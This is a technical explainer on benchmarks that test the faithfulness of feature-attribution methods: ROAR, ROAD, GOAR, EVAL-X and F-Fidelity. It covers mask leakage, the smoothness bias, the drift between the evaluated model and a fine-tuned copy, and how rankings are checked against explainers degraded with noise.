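A model's robustness to masked inputs depends on its training as well as its architecture. Blücher and colleagues used two ResNet50s, one of which had been trained with heavy data augmentation (altered copies of the images). That model confidently recognized pictures largely covered in flat color that the other could not. The pictures were the same for both models, so how odd a picture looks to a person is a poor guide to what is out of distribution for a given model. Evaluators can aim for this robustness by retraining the model on masked inputs, as the ROAR benchmark does, or by fine-tuning it briefly, as F-Fidelity does.

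None of this is possible if the evaluator can see only the model's outputs. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* proposes correcting the logits instead, z → Wz + b, with W and b fitted so that the corrected prediction on a masked input agrees with the original prediction on the whole input. On medical images, text and tables, this consistently reduced the bias and sometimes did better than retraining. It works best with a separate correction for each share of the input removed, because the bias changes with the amount of masking. But the correction is fitted to recover the original answer even where the mask has hidden the real evidence for it, so it could also hide some of the drop that a faithfulness test is meant to measure.

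## Retraining the model on masked inputs

An evaluator can train a model on images masked in the same way as the test images, instead of looking for a harmless replacement value. A patch of flat color is then no longer unusual, so any loss of accuracy should come from the missing information. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a benchmark called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain).

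### How ROAR works

1. Train a model on the original data.
2. Run the explainer on every training and test image, and rank the pixels of each image by their scores.
3. Replace the top 10% of pixels in every image with the dataset's average color.
4. Train a new model with the same architecture from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels, and the whole procedure for each explainer.

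The best explainer is the one whose removals lower accuracy the most. As baselines, Hooker and colleagues included a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in an image without using the model. They used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird photographs) and Food-101 (food photographs). Including those for a reversed version of the test, they made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, a total of 2,700, which few groups have the computing power to do. *IROF* (2020), which proposes a metric that needs less computation, estimates that running ROAR on its own set of explainers would take 241 days on eight GPUs.

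Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut the original ImageNet network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar input rather than missing information.

### Explainers that lost to guessing

The paper's best-known result is that common explainers did worse than the random ranking. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained ImageNet networks. The last column comes from the reversed test, keep and retrain (KAR), which keeps the top pixels and replaces the rest.

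| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Sobel edges | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Gradient saliency | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 63.3% |

Guided Backprop is a gradient method that blocks negative signals during backpropagation. At 90% removal, it did worse than the random ranking on all three datasets, as did gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than a single gradient. The only variants that did much better than random were SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. VarGrad reduced accuracy to 10.4%.

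Hooker and colleagues gave little weight to KAR because the explainers' scores were close together. Yet their own figures show that the basic explainers are no better than random only when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first. When the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first and only the top 10% remain, all three beat random, but SmoothGrad-Squared does not. Their advantage over random is larger on Birdsnap, where the retrained model reaches 57.5% accuracy with the pixels chosen by gradient saliency and 37.2% with randomly chosen pixels.

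Cai and colleagues trace part of the problem to the sign of the scores. Suppose whiskers add 1 to a network's score for "cat" and 3 to its score for "lynx". Because they raise "lynx" more, they lower the probability of "cat", and an explainer of that probability gives them a negative score. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so the whiskers stay in the picture. With the better evidence gone, a retrained network can use the whiskers to recognize cats, and its accuracy stays high.

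The remedy is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. Hooker and colleagues had already tried squaring the scores, which gives the same ranking, and found that it lifted the basic explainers slightly above random. The sign can therefore explain why these explainers did worse than random, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so much better.

### Class information in the shape of the hole

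Retraining also lets the new model learn from the mask itself. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this effect using mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally likely classes, one bit is enough to identify the class. Mutual information also limits accuracy. If an image carries half a bit about the class, the best possible classifier is right between 75% and 89% of the time.

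Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after the evaluator has filled the holes. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is what a retrained model can learn about the class from the filled image, so it determines the ROAR score. The first term on the right, the feature information, is what the image reveals about the class to someone who already knows the mask, and it is the quantity the evaluator wants. The second term, the mask information, is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The third term, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the filled image.

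Their example is a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explainer marks the object, and the evaluator paints it black. If the background is the same for both classes, the feature information is zero. But the black patch is on the left for one class and on the right for the other, so the mask information is one bit. The patch is visible in the image, so knowing the mask adds nothing and the mitigator is zero. The total is one bit, which lets the retrained model classify every picture correctly, so a perfect explainer gets the worst possible score.

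If the fill matched the background so well that the hole was undetectable, the mask would provide a full bit of information beyond what the image shows. The mitigator would then cancel the mask information, the retrained model would perform at chance, and the explainer would get the correct score.

When the evaluator removes the least relevant pixels first, this leakage raises an explainer's score instead of lowering it. An explainer could get a perfect score by ranking the top of the image as least relevant for one class and the bottom for the other, whatever the image contains.

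Rong and colleagues measured the leak by training a network on masks alone for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the full images. A second small network could tell almost perfectly which pixels the evaluator had replaced with a fixed color, so the mitigator was close to zero. The same SmoothGrad version ranked last of four related explainers under MoRF and first under LeRF, as expected if its masks leaked the class.

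### Hiding the hole

ROAD (RemOve And Debias) instead uses a fill that is harder to detect. This fill, called noisy linear imputation, sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbors, with a weight of 1/6 for each neighbor that shares a side with it and 1/12 for each diagonal neighbor. Because many of those neighbors have also been removed, the evaluator solves one system of linear equations for all the removed pixels together. The evaluator then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect the filled pixels by finding exact averages of their neighbors.

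The filled images also look more like ordinary photographs, so the original model handles them better and retraining matters less. Rong and colleagues tested this by ranking eight explainers in several ways and computing Spearman's correlation between the rankings. They report the CIFAR-10 results in their main text and the Food-101 results in their appendix.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, fixed color | CIFAR-10, noisy linear | Food-101, fixed color | Food-101, noisy linear |
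|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The results strongly support skipping retraining on both datasets, since every value in the two lower rows is above 0.8 with the new fill. Skipping it also reduces computation by about 99%. Scoring one explainer on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

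The case for consistency between the removal orders is weaker. ROAD, the version without retraining, produces unrelated MoRF and LeRF rankings on Food-101. Rong and colleagues say the explainers' curves nearly coincide on this dataset, so small differences can reorder them. They also note that perfect agreement might not be desirable. The two orders test necessity and sufficiency, which can favor different explanations even when no information leaks.

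Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) tested ROAD on a wider range of data in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. They ranked eight explainers on two networks, one trained on satellite images and the other on Food-101, in both removal orders. No two of the four rankings had a correlation above 0.8, and ROAD was no more consistent than blanking out the pixels. Part of this disagreement may be real, because an explainer can be faithful to one network and not to another. Either way, a ROAD ranking from one model is a poor guide to the ranking for another.

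### Blurring a heatmap improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2026) raise a different objection to both ROAR and ROAD in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, first posted in 2023. They start from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal, without looking at anything else, cannot add information about its source. Blurring a heatmap therefore cannot make it more informative about the model. If blurring improves the ROAR score, then a better score does not prove that a heatmap is more informative.

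They first show that this can happen with two features, both fair coin flips, where the label equals feature 1. The explainer names whichever feature the model relies on. If a badly trained model relies on feature 2, the faithful explanation gets a terrible score, because the evaluator removes feature 2 and the retrained model predicts the label from feature 1. If a processing step then changes every explanation to name feature 1, the evaluator removes feature 1 and the retrained model can only guess. The score is now perfect, although the explanation is the same for every model and so gives no information about any of them.

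Song and colleagues ran experiments on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and photographs of birds (CUB-200). On each dataset, they tested nine kinds of heatmap, including controls that ignore the model, and removed 10, 30 or 50% of the pixels, which gave 81 comparisons. They processed each heatmap with either a Gaussian blur or max-pooling, which gives each pixel the highest score in its neighborhood.

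| Benchmark | Improved by max-pooling | Improved by Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

These counts reflect only the direction of each change, and some of the improvements were small. Grad-CAM gave mixed results, probably because its heatmaps are already coarse. ROAD's better method of filling in masked pixels did not remove the effect.

The data processing inequality alone doesn't show that the benchmarks are wrong to prefer the blurred versions. Averaging noisy measurements adds no information either, but it can bring an estimate closer to the truth, and blurring might do the same for a noisy heatmap. Song and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing two random masks on the bird photographs. A retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy when half of each image was removed as scattered pixels, but only 28.2% when half was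 removed as one solid rectangle. Neither mask depends on the model, so the difference comes entirely from the mask's shape. The network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbors, which a solid rectangle also removes.

Mask smoothness also predicts the scores of real explainers. Song and colleagues measured it by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighboring mask pixels, which is low for smooth masks. Across explainers, a linear fit on total variation explained 82 to 95% of the variance in retrained accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of the image removed.

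This changes how to interpret the original results, in which SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did best. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two explainers seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels all over the image. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), one reviewer warned that the scores might depend on how coarse a heatmap is. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later reported that an explainer slightly behind Grad-CAM on ROAR caught up once its heatmaps were smoothed.

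ROAR remains in use. Sarpong and Commey call it one of the more defensible criteria because it controls for distribution shift. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it to argue that its explainer best identifies the features essential to the model's decisions, citing a fall in retrained accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30% with half the pixels removed. A check on smoothness would make that conclusion safer, and Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation with every ROAR score.

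### Moving the input instead of deleting pixels

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) object to removing whole pixels, first because the result depends on the choice of coordinates. If two images differ in many pixels, ROAR must delete all of those pixels before a model confuses the two images. In rotated coordinates, the same images could differ along a single axis, and one deletion would be enough.

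The second complaint matters more in practice. Suppose two images differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 2 in the second. One explainer gives these pixels scores of 1 and 2, and another gives them 2 and 1. The first explainer is right about their relative importance, but the retrained model loses accuracy only when both pixels are masked, so the two explainers tie.

GOAR moves the input x against the direction of the explainer's score vector v, to x − v. The result may not look like a real image, and a retrained model could learn to recognize the shift itself, which is another form of mask leakage. Park and colleagues therefore add a little noise and clean the image with a diffusion model, a generator trained to turn noisy images into realistic ones. They then retrain the model and count the examples it has misclassified at any strength of shift so far. The count is cumulative because an image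 pushed far enough can become recognizable again. Without the cleaning step, every explainer scored below a random direction.

One test of GOAR used artificial data with 64 features, in which one class is centered on +1 in every feature and the other on −1. The explanations being ranked were copies of the correct direction with increasing amounts of noise mixed in. GOAR ranked the less noisy directions higher, while ROAR and ROAD gave all of them the same curve, since a retrained model can tell the classes apart from whatever features are left. On income data, with a simple model whose important features were known, GOAR's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the explainers' overlap with those features, compared with −0.75 for ROAR. GOAR did badly on one of the six measures for that dataset, as its correlation with agreement on the signs of the attribution scores was only 0.15.

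The method needs a diffusion model for each dataset, and cleaning CIFAR-10 once takes three to four minutes on one GPU. It may also favor explainers that output gradients. A gradient is a direction in which to move the input, but Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are contributions to the output, and subtracting them from pixel values has no obvious meaning. This could be one reason gradient saliency and SmoothGrad did consistently best in the GOAR experiments. Park and colleagues accept pixel removal when the aim is to rank individual pixels, although their second complaint still applies.

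### What a retrained model can tell us

Another NeurIPS reviewer raised a more basic problem with all retraining benchmarks, which is that they judge an explanation of one model by the accuracy of a different model. In the reviewer's example, each image of a handwritten digit has a patch in the corner that reveals the label. If the original model uses only the patch, a faithful explainer highlights it. The evaluator then removes the patch, and the retrained model learns to recognize the digit from its shape instead. Accuracy stays high, so the explainer gets a bad score even though it correctly identified what the original model used.

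Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the original and retrained models differ, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. The random rectangle is a counterexample, since it lowers accuracy a great deal even though it is chosen without using a model. They also accept that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is gone, and suggest looking for a sudden drop as larger shares of the pixels are removed.

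The opposite mismatch appears in the artificial data that they used to validate ROAR. Each example has 16 features,

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

and the label depends on whether z is positive. The vector a is nonzero only in the first four features, so only these carry the signal z. The much larger disturbance η enters all 16 through d, and ε is a small noise term. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst order, the 12 without signal first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it did not fall until those 12 were gone, and they took this as evidence that only ROAR had recognized the bad ranking.

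But the fitted model does use the other 12 features. They measure the disturbance, and the model uses them to subtract it from the four features that carry the signal. Removing them disrupts this correction, so the original model gets worse. A new model can learn to make the correction with the remaining four alone. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original model relied on the 12 features, even though a model could do without them, as ROAR showed.

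Cai and colleagues describe this as a gap between what the model has learned and what the data contain. They argue for keeping the top features instead of removing them, because it is easier to show that the kept pixels are useful than that nothing useful is left elsewhere. They also propose fine-tuning the original model instead of training a new one, and the most restricted version changes only the final layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this version is 100 times faster than full retraining. The hidden layers stay the same, so the score still depends on what they can extract from the kept pixels. However, the new final layer may put weight on features that the old one ignored.

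## Fine-tuning once on random masks and removing only part of the explanation

ROAR trains a new model for every explainer, and that model can learn the class from the shape of the explainer's masks. F-Fidelity avoids both problems by fine-tuning one copy of the original model on random masks and using that copy to score every explainer. It also removes only a random part of each explanation, which keeps the altered input closer to the original. Both ideas are older than F-Fidelity. Partial removal comes from R-Fidelity, a metric for graph networks, and training on random masks goes back at least to 2021.

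### Removing part of the explanation

Graph networks have the same out-of-distribution problem as image classifiers. Zheng and colleagues give the example of MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations. The accepted explanation for a mutagenic molecule is a nitro group (NO₂), which has only two edges in the graph. Computing Fid− therefore requires the network to classify a two-edge graph, although it was trained only on whole molecules.

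R-Fidelity removes a random share α of the chosen part, repeats this many times and averages the results. In the version that the F-Fidelity paper uses,

RFid+ = averageᵢ [ 1(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) − P( f(χ⁺(xᵢ)) = yᵢ ) ]

RFid− = averageᵢ [ 1(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) − P( f(χ⁻(xᵢ)) = yᵢ ) ]

χ⁺ removes ⌊α⁺s⌋ random components from the s that the explainer ranked highest, and χ⁻ removes ⌈α⁻(n − s)⌉ random components from the other n − s. P is the probability over these random choices. As with the plain scores, a higher RFid+ and a lower RFid− are better.

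Setting α to 1 gives plain Fid+ and Fid−, while setting it to 0 removes nothing, so every explainer scores zero. Values in between are a compromise, because removing less keeps inputs closer to the training data but also shrinks the differences between explainers' scores. The graph paper defines its second parameter the other way round, as the share of non-explanation edges that stay in the graph. Its experiments set the two parameters to 0.1 and 0.9, which removes a tenth of the edges from either the explanation or the rest of the graph, and use 50 random samples.

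In an additive model, removing only part of the explanation does not change the ranking of explainers. Removing a random share α of a set of features lowers the output, on average, by α times the set's total contribution, so for sets of a given size, every explainer's average drop shrinks by the same factor.

However, RFid+ can be low for a correct explanation if it contains duplicate features. In the earlier model, the output is the larger of x₁ and x₂, both equal to 1. An explanation that names both features has a Fid+ of 1, because removing both brings the output to 0. With α = 0.5, R-Fidelity removes only one of them, and the output stays at 1. RFid+ is then 0, the same as for an explanation made up of features that the model ignores.

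Zheng and colleagues also prove that the difference RFid+ − RFid− ranks explainers correctly in an idealized task, where a fixed pattern of edges determines each class and the classifier becomes less reliable the further a graph is from the typical ones. These explainers differ only in how often they return the right pattern. The result holds in the limit as the removed share shrinks to zero, so it doesn't directly support a value such as 0.5.

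In the F-Fidelity paper, Zheng and colleagues point out two weaknesses of R-Fidelity. Some classifiers fail when even a small part of the input is removed, and removing only a share of a large explanation can still remove much of the input. For example, half of an explanation that covers 80% of an image is 40% of the image. F-Fidelity fine-tunes the classifier to make it less fragile and caps removals to deal with large explanations.

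### Training on masks that no explainer chose

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied explainers that are themselves neural networks. One network, the selector, picks the important features, and another, the predictor, predicts the label from them. When the two are trained together, the selector can learn to encode the label in its choice of features. L2X, one such explainer, reached 96.0% accuracy on handwritten digits with a single pixel per image. The pixel's value hardly mattered, because the predictor could identify the digit from the pixel's position.

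ROAR would miss this, since a retrained model could learn the same code. Jethani and colleagues therefore proposed EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator q to maximize

E[ log q( y | m(x, r) ) ], with each rⱼ equal to 0 or 1 with probability ½

The masking function m hides feature j when rⱼ is 0. The masks do not depend on the input, so they cannot encode information about it. If training succeeds perfectly, q gives the true probability of each label given any subset of the features. Jethani and colleagues compared q with models trained separately on each subset and found similar results.

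Under EVAL-X, the accuracy of L2X's single pixels fell to 11.4%, about chance for ten digits. On chest X-rays labeled as showing either an enlarged or a normal heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%.

EVAL-X learns from the labels, so its score measures what the selected features reveal about the label and doesn't depend on the model being explained. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object that such a score may not reflect faithfulness to that model. They instead use random masks to train the model that will do the task. Each training batch contains each of its texts twice with the same label, once whole and once with only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens (words or parts of words).

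Their unusual reason for doing this is that a model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends on accidents such as its random starting weights. Suppose a model learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and an evaluator replaces each word with a mask token. The model then gives the same answer for every input, and nothing in the training data determined that answer. An explanation that depends on it tells the user little about what the model learned. They argue that the cause of a drop in confidence is still clear for a fixed model, because the evaluator replaced some features and the output changed.

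Training on masks lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six text datasets, but raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points. It also made the choice of filler matter much less. With ordinary training on film-review sentences, replacing tokens with zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing them with the mask token. After mask training on a dataset of sentence pairs, the largest significant difference between any two fillers was 2.23 points.

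*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) likewise builds masking into the fine-tuning of the task model, using language models that already have a token for missing words. With either method, the evaluator tests the model that people use instead of a second model. But neither method helps someone who has already trained a model without masks and does not want to replace it.

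Random masks also do not guarantee a correct ranking. Park and colleagues compared EVAL-X scores with known explanations on three tabular datasets, using six measures of agreement for each. Of the 18 correlations, 17 were negative, so explainers closer to the known explanation tended to get worse scores. Park and colleagues were promoting a rival metric, but their result suggests that a benchmark can misrank explainers even when no explainer influenced its training.

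### The F-Fidelity procedure

F-Fidelity leaves the original model as it is and works with a copy. An evaluator follows these steps:

1. Copy the trained model f and fine-tune the copy, fʳ, on training inputs with up to a share β of their components masked at random. The loss is L = E[ ℓ( fʳ(x − P_β⊙x), y ) ], where P_β marks the components to remove, y is the true label, and ℓ is the ordinary training loss, such as cross-entropy.
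2. Run the explainer on each test input and take the top s of its n components as the explanation.
3. Cap the shares to remove at α⁺ = min(α, βn/s) for the explanation and α⁻ = min(α, βn/(n − s)) for the rest, so that neither removal exceeds βn components.
4. Remove a random share α⁺ of the explanation N times, and record how often the copy still gives the right label. Do the same with a share α⁻ of the rest.
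5. Subtract each of these accuracies from the copy's accuracy on the whole inputs. The results are FFid+ and FFid−.

The defaults are β = 0.1, α = 0.5 and N = 50. With 50 draws, the standard error of the measured accuracy for one image is at most 0.07, and averaging over many images reduces it further. Zheng and colleagues varied all three settings on 400 images of colored digits and found that the ranking of explainers was stable.

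A 32×32 image has 1,024 pixels, so the default cap is 102. The table compares the number of pixels each score removes.

| Explanation size | Fid+ | FFid+ | Fid− | FFid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51 | 25 | 973 | 102 |
| 10% | 102 | 51 | 922 | 102 |
| 20% | 205 | 102 | 819 | 102 |
| 50% | 512 | 102 | 512 | 102 |
| 95% | 973 | 102 | 51 | 26 |

When the explanation covers up to 20% of the image, FFid+ removes half of its pixels. For larger explanations, it always removes 102 pixels, however many the explanation contains, so the score reflects their average importance rather than their combined importance. An explainer that selects the whole image therefore loses its advantage on FFid+, because the 102 pixels can come from anywhere in it. It still gets a perfect 0 on FFid−, because there are no pixels outside the explanation to remove.

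The cap changes the meaning of Fid− even more. At a size of 5%, plain Fid− keeps 51 pixels and tests whether they are sufficient for the prediction. FFid− keeps those 51 and 871 others, so it tests only whether the prediction holds without a random tenth of the rest of the image. An explanation that misses most of the evidence could still score close to 0, because most of that evidence stays in the image.

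Zheng and colleagues designed the evaluation masks to stay within the distribution that the copy learned from, but the arrangement of the missing pixels may fall outside it even though their number does not. A random training mask that removes 102 pixels removes about 20 from any given region of 205 pixels. When the explanation is that region, the evaluation mask removes all 102 from it, which is half of the region. Training on random patches, which the method also allows, would reduce this difference. Without patch training, F-Fidelity might share some of ROAR's preference for smooth heatmaps.

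### What the fine-tuning achieves

Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy before and after fine-tuning, with 0, 5 and 10% of each input masked at random. They used small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100), sensor readings for detecting boiler faults (Boiler), and sentences from film reviews (SST2). The LSTMs in the table are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time.

| Data and model | Original: 0 / 5 / 10% masked | Fine-tuned: 0 / 5 / 10% masked |
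|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 73.2 / 56.7 / 41.8 | 73.1 / 73.1 / 73.0 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 50.3 / 46.2 / 39.9 | 46.9 / 47.1 / 47.3 |
| Boiler, LSTM | 80.1 / 67.8 / 61.5 | 77.2 / 72.6 / 73.2 |
| Boiler, convolutional network | 82.2 / 68.9 / 57.9 | 86.4 / 74.0 / 63.9 |
| SST2, LSTM | 82.5 / 80.3 / 79.8 | 82.7 / 80.2 / 79.2 |
| SST2, transformer | 80.9 / 77.3 / 73.3 | 80.7 / 81.1 / 78.9 |

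The method worked best on the ResNet. Masking a random 10% of pixels lowered the original model's accuracy by 31 points but had almost no effect on the fine-tuned copy, so a drop in the copy's accuracy is much more likely to come from missing information. The main exception is the convolutional network for boiler data. Its accuracy rose overall after fine-tuning, but masking 10% of the input still lowered it by 22.5 points, compared with 24.3 before.

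An ablation on the CIFAR-100 ResNet compared plain Fidelity, plain Fidelity on the fine-tuned copy, and full F-Fidelity, using SmoothGrad-Squared explanations with varying amounts of added noise. Fine-tuning alone clearly improved the ranking, and F-Fidelity did best. The ablation left out partial removal without fine-tuning, but the paper's main results include it as R-Fidelity, which already ranked the explanations nearly perfectly in this setup. The ablation therefore does not show that F-Fidelity needs both fine-tuning and partial removal, although fine-tuning made more of a difference with Grad-CAM explanations.

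F-Fidelity is faster than ROAR. Scoring two explainers on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images, took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR. Fine-tuning ran for 100 passes through the data and took 2,925 seconds, about as long as retraining once for ROAR. F-Fidelity saves time because it fine-tunes only once and doesn't have to explain all 100,000 training images, which took ROAR 11 to 12 minutes per explainer.

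F-Fidelity is slower at the evaluation stage, taking about 550 seconds per explainer compared with about 120, because it makes 50 draws for each image. Using ten draws reduces this to 180 seconds. For ten explainers, F-Fidelity would take about 8,400 seconds in total with the default 50 draws, and ROAR would take about 36,900. The original ROAR benchmark by Hooker and colleagues would take even longer, because it retrains at every removal level, while these timings include only one retraining per explainer.

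### Whether the copy is still the same model

The main objection to F-Fidelity, also raised against ROAR, is that it tests a different model from the one the explainer explained. Both accuracies in the final subtraction come from the fine-tuned copy, and the original model supplies only the explanations and the starting weights. TrustAI4S Lab's *Finetune Fidelity (F-Fidelity)*, the method's project page, calls the copy a "proxy model". The copy learns from the true labels rather than the original's outputs, so nothing in its training rewards it for relying on the same features as the original.

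A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and both always equal the label, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Removing a feature sets it to 0. The original model uses only x₁. Fine-tuning a copy on masks that sometimes hide x₁ trains it to use x₂ when x₁ is missing. On inputs with neither feature removed, the two models agree and are always right.

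Suppose an explainer correctly identifies x₁, and the evaluator removes it. The original model's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, which is chance, so Fid+ is 0.5. The fine-tuned copy still predicts correctly from x₂, so its Fid+ is 0. An explainer that wrongly identifies x₂ also gets 0 with the copy. Because fine-tuning has made the copy robust to these removals, the test no longer distinguishes the correct explanation from the wrong one.

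Zheng and colleagues compared the copy's predictions with the original's on CIFAR-100 for several values of β. On whole images, the two models usually agreed and were about equally accurate. A larger β made the copy more robust but reduced its agreement with the original. Some copies kept more than 60% accuracy with half of the pixels missing. Zheng and colleagues recommend moderate values, such as 0.1, to balance robustness and agreement. They argue that random masking resembles dropout, a standard training technique that switches off random units, and that it smooths the model's behavior around each input while preserving the main boundaries between classes.

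The fine-tuned model must agree with the original on whole images, but this does not resolve the objection, since the models in the two-feature example also agree perfectly on whole images. Agreement on masked images cannot resolve it either, because fine-tuning is meant to replace the original model's unreliable predictions on those images.

Zheng and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM heatmaps for the original model and the copy on Tiny-ImageNet, and found that the heatmaps highlighted similar regions. This comparison is more relevant, but they made it by eye, and it assumes that Grad-CAM is faithful to both models, which is the kind of claim the metric is supposed to test.

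An evaluator could compare F-Fidelity's original model and its copy more directly, using the method from *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when an open language model can help explain a closed one. That paper separately measures whether two models make similar predictions and whether removing the same single input affects them in similar ways. It warns that models can agree on outputs while disagreeing about which inputs drive them. In F-Fidelity's case, removing one small patch at a time would keep the images fairly familiar to both models. Training the copy to reproduce the original's predictions instead of the true labels might also reduce the drift.

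There is evidence that training on masks can change which explainer scores better. Hase and colleagues ran LIME and Anchors, which searches for a few words that almost always produce the same prediction, on ordinary and mask-trained models for the dataset of sentence pairs. They compared the explainers on sufficiency, where lower is better. On the ordinary models, Anchors scored 11.9 percentage points and LIME 20.0. On the mask-trained models, LIME scored 27.1 and Anchors 31.0. The explainers were rerun on each model, and the training masks hid up to 95% of the tokens. F-Fidelity's masks hide much less of the input, so it may change rankings less.

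In the F-Fidelity test on full-size ImageNet photographs, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on 5,000 images and then scored explainers on 500 of the same images. The fine-tuned copy may have memorized those images, in which case it could classify them correctly with parts missing for reasons unrelated to the original model. Grad-CAM beat gradient saliency (FFid+ of 0.112 against 0.067). This result is plausible because Grad-CAM also won on Tiny-ImageNet, where the test images were separate from the training images. Zheng and colleagues say that the ImageNet copy is suitable only for comparing explainers on that set of images.

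### When plain Fidelity is enough

If the original model stays accurate when features are missing, fine-tuning brings little benefit and may produce a model that behaves differently from the original. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest first masking random parts of the input and measuring the original model's accuracy. They prefer plain Fidelity if accuracy hardly changes and recommend F-Fidelity if it drops sharply. In their view, many text models are robust to this masking, while image and time-series models usually are not.

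They give no threshold, and some of their results fall in between. With 10% of the input masked, the SST2 LSTM loses 2.6 points and the CIFAR-100 ResNet loses 31.4, so these two are easy to classify. The SST2 transformer loses 7.6 points, which is closer to the vision transformer's loss of 10.4 than to that of the LSTM, the other text model.

A test at 10% removal also provides little evidence about plain Fidelity at large explanation sizes, where Fid+ can remove 95% of the input. Hase and colleagues removed 20 to 80% of the tokens at random, and at those levels mask training improved some text classifiers considerably. An evaluator using plain Fidelity should therefore check the model's accuracy at the removal levels the comparison will use.

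## Checking a metric against explainers degraded on purpose

A ranking of explainers can look plausible and still be wrong, so a metric needs testing on explainers whose correct order is known. Zheng and colleagues create such an order by degrading one reasonable explainer by increasing amounts. All the evidence that F-Fidelity ranks explainers better than older metrics comes from this test.

### Six versions of one explainer

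Zheng and colleagues mix random noise into an explainer's scores at six levels, usually 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They assume that more noise makes an explanation less faithful, so a metric should rank the clean version first and the noisiest last.

For photographs, the starting explainers are SmoothGrad-Squared and Grad-CAM, on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64×64-pixel images in 200 classes. For time series and text, the starting explainer is Integrated Gradients. The time series are the Boiler recordings and PAM, a set of 534 sensor recordings of people doing eight kinds of activity. The texts are the SST2 film reviews and the BoolQ yes-or-no questions. On PAM the noise rises only to 0.5, in steps of 0.1, so neighboring versions are harder to tell apart.

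The test correlates each version's noise level with its score. The ideal correlation is −1 for Fid+, which should fall as noise rises, and +1 for Fid−, which should increase. Zheng and colleagues label these two correlations MoRF and LeRF. They also correlate the two scores with each other, where the ideal is −1.

The macro correlation, which uses the area under the curve, can differ a lot from the micro correlation, which is averaged over the 19 sizes from 5% to 95%. For Grad-CAM on Tiny-ImageNet, plain Fidelity has a macro correlation of −0.97 and a micro correlation of −0.42, so its ranking is nearly right by area but not at many individual sizes.

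### How coarse a ranking of six is

With six items, Spearman's formula reduces to ρ = 1 − Σd²/35, where d is again the difference between an item's places in the two rankings. There are only 720 possible orders, so one can count how often a random order would score at least as high.

| Σd² | ρ | Example of the error | Random orders at least this good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | none | 0.1% |
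| 2 | 0.94 | one pair of neighbors swapped | 0.8% |
| 6 | 0.83 | all three pairs of neighbors swapped | 2.9% |
| 14 | 0.60 | 2, 4, 3, 1, 5, 6 | 12% |
| 26 | 0.26 | several versions far out of place | 33% |

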